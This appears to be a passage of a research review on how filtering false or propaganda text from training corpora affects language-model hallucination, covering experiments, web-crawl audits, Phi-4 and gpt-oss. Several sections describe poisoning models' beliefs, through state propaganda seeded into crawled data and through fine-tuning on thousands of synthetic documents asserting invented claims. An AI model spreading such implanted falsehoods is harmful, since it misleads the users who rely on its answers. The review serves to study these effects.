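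These effects barely show up on general benchmarks. Training on the false capitals lowered Qwen3.5-9B's MMLU score by 4.39 points, but training on the true capitals lowered it almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference could easily be chance.

### The bushfire posts

The same paper includes what is effectively a very small truth-filter experiment. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral background text in the same positions. The neutral version approximates deleting the posts and filling the space with other text.

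The researchers asked each model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. They also asked how many people had faced charges for lighting them, and checked whether the reply fell on the wrong side of two thresholds, 50 and 100:

| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests | Wrong outcomes at the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| neutral text | 1 of 36 | 68 of 96 |
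| corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 48 of 96 |

Deleting the posts almost eliminated the arson story from the models' answers, but it reduced errors about the number much less. Models trained on neutral text often answered 133, a figure that was not in the posts, so they still gave false answers without having read the falsehood. Training on the corrected posts reduced those errors further, though no model gave the right figure of 24 at the end of training. Deleting the posts worked better than keeping them on both measures, which counts against the fifth premise, at least for a filter precise enough to delete only misleading text.

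Keeping the posts also led to invented numbers. Of the 15 answers that said people had been arrested for arson, only seven gave the posts' figure of 183, and others gave 133, 13 or 18.

The experiment used one news story and one model, trained three times in each condition. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, far more than a single rumour would occupy in a web corpus. As in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, the model had already been pretrained, so its pretraining data may have included the story.

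Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described it as "arrests for arson" still produced arson claims in 58.3% of answers. Passages that gave 183 but referred to charges produced no arson claims, although models often repeated 183. A truth filter that checked only figures would therefore keep the passages that led models to make false arson claims.

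### Propaganda in the crawl

In these experiments, researchers chose how much false text to include. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) is an audit of Common Crawl's actual contents. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council that tracks disinformation, searched the archive for pages from the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that uses AI tools to publish in bulk. It found 37 English-language pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

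A monthly release of Common Crawl holds about two billion items, so even if all 40,000 Pravda pages were in a single release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. That is close to the smallest share that Graf and colleagues tested, but they used 40 exchanges on one subject, whereas the Pravda pages cover many stories and have not yet been filtered.

DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learned from these pages, because the training data for the largest base model available to it, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023. It instead tested the model on a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. When given the opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word.

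So at least one false article, or a copy of it, got through Meta's filters. But a base model can complete any text it has memorised, so the completion doesn't show that a chatbot built from that model would assert the claim when a user asks about it. Archiving doesn't guarantee memorisation either. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, "Reliable Russian News", and DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. DFRLab's forecast that Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" goes beyond what an audit of exposure can support.

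Better evidence of an effect comes from Chinese-language text. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus, matched text that the Chinese state had written or coordinated. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. The researchers then pretrained Llama 2 13B further on such text. After 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. But favourable answers are not necessarily false, and text used in a separate last stage of training probably affects a model more than the same text scattered through a whole corpus.

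In smaller languages, a developer who distrusts state media may have little other text to use. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media accounts for up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. These outlets presumably also report many ordinary facts, such as who won an election abroad or when a bridge opened, and filtering by source would delete those too.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes Russian state propaganda by source and treats some topics in Russian separately, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on them and leaves mostly the official one. Filtering is unusually well justified in that situation because the true pages that would normally outnumber the false ones are missing from the web.

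### Gaps in credible information

A shortage of true pages may matter more than the number of false ones. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's journal on misinformation, tests this for chatbots connected to search engines. In April 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on claims from the Pravda network and collected 416 answers. The company NewsGuard had earlier reported that chatbots repeated such claims a third of the time. In this study, 5% of the answers supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified.

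Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to very specific questions about matters that mainstream outlets had not covered. The chatbots hardly ever cited Pravda on widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that the main problem is "data voids", topics on which credible sources are scarce, rather than a deliberate campaign to influence the models. But the specific questions also closely followed the wording of Pravda stories, so a search engine might have returned those stories even if better sources had existed. Thirteen questions are too few to separate the two explanations well.

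It also concerns pages that a chatbot finds while answering, and says little directly about pretraining. Still, a filter can create a similar gap in a corpus. Suppose three pages report an obscure event correctly and one reports it wrongly, and a filter keeps each page with a probability of 0.3, regardless of truth. The chance that only the wrong page survives is:

0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.10

In about a quarter of cases, no page survives, and the model must guess or abstain. In another tenth, the only surviving page is false, although correct pages outnumbered wrong ones three to one before filtering. With 300 correct pages and 100 wrong ones, the same filter would almost never leave more wrong pages than correct ones. An indiscriminate filter can therefore lead a model to learn falsehoods as well as fabricate answers, but mainly about obscure subjects.

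### Reading bad text in order to recognise it

Keeping some bad text on purpose may also help. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of a corpus made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version was trained on the same amount of clean text from C4 and a different amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse.

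The more 4chan text a model had read, the better it detected toxicity. Without further treatment it also wrote more abuse, as one would expect. But later attempts to clean it up worked better. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on a test called ToxiGen, where lower is better:

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean corpus | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
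| fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a pattern linked to toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues suggest that this works better after exposure to toxic text because a model represents more concepts than it can keep separate. A concept that is rare in the training data shares its internal pattern with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it disturbs them too. More examples give it a more distinct pattern. The benefit peaked at about 10% toxic text and shrank beyond that, though the researchers expect the peak to differ for other models.

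*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports contrary evidence. Refusal training on medical questions worked better on its token-filtered models than on the unfiltered baseline, although the filtered models had learned far less medicine. The two results can both be right if recognising a subject takes less knowledge than writing about it. The models that read medical words without being trained to predict them could presumably still tell medical questions from others. In principle, a developer could treat false text the same way, first finding the false words and then letting the model read them without training it to predict them.

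Results on toxicity may not carry over to falsehood, because wording usually reveals abuse but often doesn't reveal falsehood. A wrong birth year for a chess player reads like the right one, and a thousand wrong birth years for other players wouldn't help a model spot it. A model that stops giving the wrong year must also learn the right one, whereas avoiding abuse is itself the developers' goal. Alansari and Luqman's worry about removing every misleading example seems reasonable for falsehoods with a recognisable style, such as miracle cures and conspiracy theories.

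Experiments suggest that training a model on a false claim can make it worse at recognizing that the claim is false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) invented 24 false claims, ranging from the plausible (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The fine-tuned model usually failed to find the error in a passage that made the claim, except with the least plausible claims. It also rated the false documents about its claim as more realistic than the original Llama did.

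Nothing in the fine-tuning text contradicted the claims, which may explain why the result differed from the 4chan experiment, where abusive posts were mixed with much more clean text. In tests on models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones adopted the claims at least as readily as the smaller ones. Mohri and colleagues' finding that large models can separate junk from useful text therefore doesn't seem to extend to well-written falsehoods.

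### Keeping false text with a label

If deleting false text risks losing facts and keeping it teaches falsehoods, one compromise is to keep it and mark it as false. Slocum and colleagues tried this by putting a warning at the top of every document. One version of the warning said that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the claim and said which parts were wrong.

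The warnings made the model less likely to adopt the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked a model directly whether such a document was trustworthy, it easily identified the warning and answered no. The way models are trained may explain the difference. Training penalizes a model for predicting a document's words poorly, and those words assert the claim. Because all the documents about a claim carried the same warning, the warning gave the model almost no help in predicting them, and the model could lower the penalty just as well by learning the claim outright.

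Slocum and colleagues found only one approach that prevented this completely, which was to replace the documents with chats. Each chat opened with an instruction that stated the claim, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When later prompted without that instruction, the fine-tuned model did not assert the claim. Putting the same instruction before ordinary documents, the kind that make up a pretraining corpus, worked only partly.

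A marker may work better if it varies with the text. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of claims, mostly false, and put a tag stating each document's claim before the text. The tags didn't call the claims false, because the aim was to make the model accept whatever the tag contained. They also mixed in ordinary chats with no tag so that the model would behave as usual when it had no claim to follow.

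They then checked whether the model could still tell 24 real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River. It kept most of this ability. Models fine-tuned in the usual way, on 10,000 untagged documents about a single false claim, lost it. This is another harm of false text, because a model that mistakes an invented river for a real one is probably more likely to describe it. But 10,000 documents in a row on one false claim is far more than a model would get from the web, and the test doesn't show whether the tagged claims themselves leaked into untagged answers.

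Labels added during pretraining have worked better, though this evidence is also about toxicity. Li and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that label text in the corpus. One adds a numerical toxicity score, and the other adds a sentence saying whether the post is toxic. When the model is later used, the prompt begins with the label for harmless text. The sentence label reduced toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.4 to 19.0, but on a second test only from 31.2 to 30.1. It also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

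A developer can score toxicity by machine, but labelling claims as true or false raises the same difficulty as a truth filter. Labelling the source is easier, and a similar marker greatly reduced the damage from junk data in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. Slocum and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models given conflicting claims favoured those that were more frequent or came from sources that looked trustworthy. A source label can help only if a reliable source covers the fact. Labelling the minor chess player's forum page would make the model learn both the wrong birth year and the right birthplace less firmly.

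## Hallucination in released models trained on heavily filtered text

Users have noticed that some models known for carefully selected or machine-written training text solve hard mathematics problems but get plain facts wrong. The two best-known cases are Microsoft's Phi models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. These models also differ from their rivals in size and in training after pretraining, which could explain much of the gap in factual accuracy, so their errors are not direct evidence that filtering causes hallucination.

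### Phi-4

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic text, which other language models had written, supplied 40% of the tokens, and rewritten web pages another 15%. Ordinary web pages supplied only 15%, after classifiers had picked out a small fraction of the best-scoring pages. The rest was code, books and academic papers. The table compares the model with others on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on SimpleQA:

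| Model | Parameters | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 56.1 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3 | 14 billion | 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 42.9 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 49.1 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 50.6 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 beats GPT-4o on science and comes last on facts. But its low SimpleQA score doesn't mean that it hallucinated more than the others. The score combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of attempted questions that it gets right:

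score = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

Suppose a model attempts all of 100 questions and gets six right, for a score of 6%. Its developers then train it to abstain when unsure, and it attempts only ten and gets three right. Its score falls to 5.5%, although its wrong answers have fallen from 94 to seven.

Something similar happened to Phi-4. Before the later training stages, it scored higher than Qwen 2.5 on SimpleQA. Abdin and colleagues then trained it to decline questions it couldn't answer, and it attempted fewer and fewer of them. They report that this greatly reduced hallucination, and they consider the final model better despite its lower SimpleQA score. The corpus probably explains little of the drop in score from Phi-3, because the two models were within 1.5 percentage points of each other on TriviaQA after pretraining, though Phi-4 could still have lost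 some of the more obscure facts that SimpleQA tests. Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when asked who somebody is, if the name is plausible, which Abdin and colleagues attribute to the model's size.

The models that Abdin and colleagues trained only for comparison are a better test of the corpus. One, with 13 billion parameters, was trained only on synthetic text. Compared with Phi-3, which was trained on both web pages and synthetic text, it scored 12.1 points higher on a coding test and 0.8 higher on MMLU, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. Replacing half of the synthetic text with rewritten web pages reduced the TriviaQA gap to 7.7 points. The researchers also report that models trained only on synthetic text hallucinated more, but they give no figure.

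This is good evidence that a model trained without ordinary web pages learns fewer facts. It is weaker evidence against filtering, because the pages the synthetic-only model lacked were themselves filtered. In another comparison, smaller models trained on more of these filtered pages scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA than those trained on the final mixture, so even a strict selection of web pages contains many facts that the synthetic text lacked.

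Microsoft's method for making synthetic text may also have removed rare facts. For one collection of questions, the developers generated several answers to each question and discarded the question if the answers all disagreed. This removes ambiguous questions, but a model's answers also tend to disagree when the fact is obscure.

Abdin and colleagues suggest another reason why keeping poor web text might not help much. They argue that if a fact appears only on web forums, a model will give it a low probability of appearing in a chatbot's reply, because the two styles differ so much. They recommend rewriting such facts in the style of a chatbot. On this view, a forum page about a minor chess player could pass the filter and still do little to help the model answer a user's question about him.

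### gpt-oss

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training text as trillions of tokens focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. *Introducing gpt-oss* adds that it was mostly English. OpenAI filtered out harmful content, especially about biological weapons. It doesn't disclose what other filters it used, how much text they removed, or how much of the remaining text was synthetic.

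The model card gives these results for SimpleQA, with o4-mini for comparison:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% |

The smaller gpt-oss model was wrong more than nine times in ten. But it scored 91.7% without tools on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, almost the same as the larger model's 92.5%. The model card describes a single dataset for both models, so the difference in factual knowledge probably comes from size. The gpt-oss models were also not unusually likely to guess, since o4-mini abstained even less often.

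Models closer in size to gpt-oss-20b make a fairer comparison. A user's post, *This model is unbelievably ignorant*, gives SimpleQA scores between 10 and 12 for two of them, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B. If those scores are right, gpt-oss-20b is clearly behind. The comparison is still rough, because gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for any one token, while the other two use all of theirs.

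The idea that filtering explains the gap comes from outsiders. Goedecke, in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, observes that the models know a lot about science but little about popular culture. He bets that OpenAI used heavily filtered or synthetic text, partly because a researcher who had led the Phi project moved to OpenAI in late 2024, but he says he has no inside knowledge. *OpenAI's gpt-oss is already old news* reports that a gpt-oss model given the opening of an ordinary document may continue with gibberish or with text in the style of ChatGPT. A largely synthetic corpus could cause this, but so could heavy training after pretraining.

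The one filter that OpenAI discloses is unlikely to have caused the hallucinations. In the experiments on removing text about dangerous biology, scores on unrelated subjects barely changed.

### Does factual text teach a model always to answer?

A blog post discussed in a June 2026 Hacker News thread (oshrimpton, 2026) offers a bolder explanation. A commenter quotes the post as saying it has been "proven" that a model trained on large volumes of highly factual text "learns to always have an answer". The quoted passage cites no experiment, only a set of hallucination rates, including 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, two large Chinese models.

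The rates come from AA-Omniscience, the test by Artificial Analysis described earlier. Its questions cover 42 topics in law, health, business and other fields. Jackson and colleagues had a GPT-5 agent write the questions from authoritative sources, and used results from many developers' models to keep the set difficult. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model errs on everyday questions. The test also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

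Both figures in the thread are accurate. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives V4 Pro a rate of 94% and a net score of −10, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a rate of 28.1%. The rates and net scores together imply the shares of right and wrong answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
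|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 43% | 53% | 3% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April 2026 | 37% | 60% | 3% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 | 37% | 53% | 10% | 84% |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 25% | 21% | 54% | 28% |

So V4 Pro was wrong on about half of the questions, not 94% of them, and hardly ever abstained. (DeepSeek has since replaced that version, as *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports.)

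The two versions of V4 Flash are evidence against the forum claim. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the July version had the same size, architecture and accuracy as the April one, but a hallucination rate about 12 points lower. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* calls the July version a fine-tune, so the two presumably share a pretraining corpus. If so, later training alone reduced wrong answers by about seven per hundred questions without reducing the overall number of right ones. The thread's comparison also needs evidence that DeepSeek's corpus was more factual than GLM-5.2's, which the scores can't provide.

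Meta, by contrast, up-sampled factual sources for *Llama 2* (2023) partly to "dampen hallucinations", though this is a stated aim and not a measured result. A more modest version of the forum claim could be true. People often admit ignorance on forums but seldom do in reference works, so a filter that prefers encyclopaedic prose may remove examples of writers saying they don't know.

Size and training dates don't explain the difference between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 either. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models with public weights generally got more questions right but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. V4 Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4 Flash, but their hallucination rates in April were almost the same. In September 2026, the lowest rate on their test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. It presumably declined nearly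 every question it couldn't answer. Fewer than 2% of the original questions had answers that first became public in 2025, so older training text puts a model at little disadvantage.

One commenter in oshrimpton's thread suggests that a model that answers all but the hardest questions may have a higher hallucination rate, because the questions left may be those on which it is hardest for the model to detect its own lack of knowledge. Results from the best recent models suggest that developers can overcome this. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. It therefore got about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong.

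### Scoring that rewards guessing

OpenAI argues that models rarely abstain partly because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose Model A abstains whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B knows the same facts but guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B will score higher because some of its guesses will be right, and a developer who chooses by score will pick it.

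The incentive changes if wrong answers cost something. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, and k the penalty for a wrong one. Answering then earns p − (1 − p) × k on average, and abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays only if:

p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a random guess at a birthday is worth making. The net score in AA-Omniscience has a penalty of one, so a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5, so that answering would be worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above one third. They suggest this because a model that declined every question would score zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they first tested.

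Kalai and colleagues want developers of the main benchmarks to stop scoring abstention as failure, because they don't think a few additional hallucination tests will solve the problem while that scoring remains. Phi-4 illustrates the pressure this scoring creates, since Microsoft had to accept a worse published score to get fewer false answers. Changing the model's behaviour took little data, as only about 5% of the examples in the larger of two rounds of preference training dealt with unknown answers or safety.

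This argument explains only why a model answers when it lacks a fact. Filtering could still be the reason it lacks that fact.

### False facts from a model's own reasoning

Later training can also teach a model new falsehoods. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses to each question and training makes the successful ones more likely. In the usual version for reasoning models, only the final answer determines success. Suppose a model's reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona, but this is then corrected and the final answer is right. Training reinforces the whole response, including the part about Arizona.

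The researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on a set of trivia questions and a set of questions about particular articles and stories. About a quarter to a half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement. The researchers turned a sample of these statements into multiple-choice questions with four options, one of which was the model's own false claim. They then measured how often the model chose that claim before and after the training step that reinforced it.

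The models chose the reinforced claims 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false claims they had produced on questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points, so general changes during training don't explain the effect. Taking a claim back made almost no difference. The models also became less likely to abstain on the reinforced claims, by 7.23% on average.

A five-point increase is modest, and choosing a false option doesn't mean that a model would state it unprompted in conversation. But the probability that the models assigned to the text of the false claims also rose sharply after the training step, and stayed higher. The labels for which statements were false came from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, so some may be wrong.

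These errors start as fabrications and then become something like learned falsehoods, except that the model learns them from its own output, so no pretraining filter could remove them. They are also easy to mistake for the effects of a poor corpus, because the models memorised false claims most strongly on the questions that were hardest for them. OpenAI used similar methods to train the gpt-oss models to reason, so the same process could have added to their errors, but Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test those models.

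### Separating the corpus from later training

Even accuracy is an unreliable measure of what a model learned from its corpus, because it depends on how many questions the model attempts. GLM-5.2 got 25% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and V4 Flash 37%, but GLM-5.2 attempted only 47% of them. If it had guessed at the rest and been right one time in five, it would have scored about 36%, almost the same as V4 Flash.

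To isolate the effect of the training text, a developer would need to compare models of the same size before any training beyond pretraining, and require them to answer every question. Results from Microsoft's synthetic-only model come closest and link a shortage of web text to a loss of facts, but Microsoft did not train a matching model on unfiltered pages. Outsiders don't know how heavily OpenAI filtered the text for gpt-oss. Released models therefore make it plausible that training on a narrow corpus reduces a model's factual knowledge, but they provide no good evidence that filtering makes a model more likely to guess when it lacks the answer.
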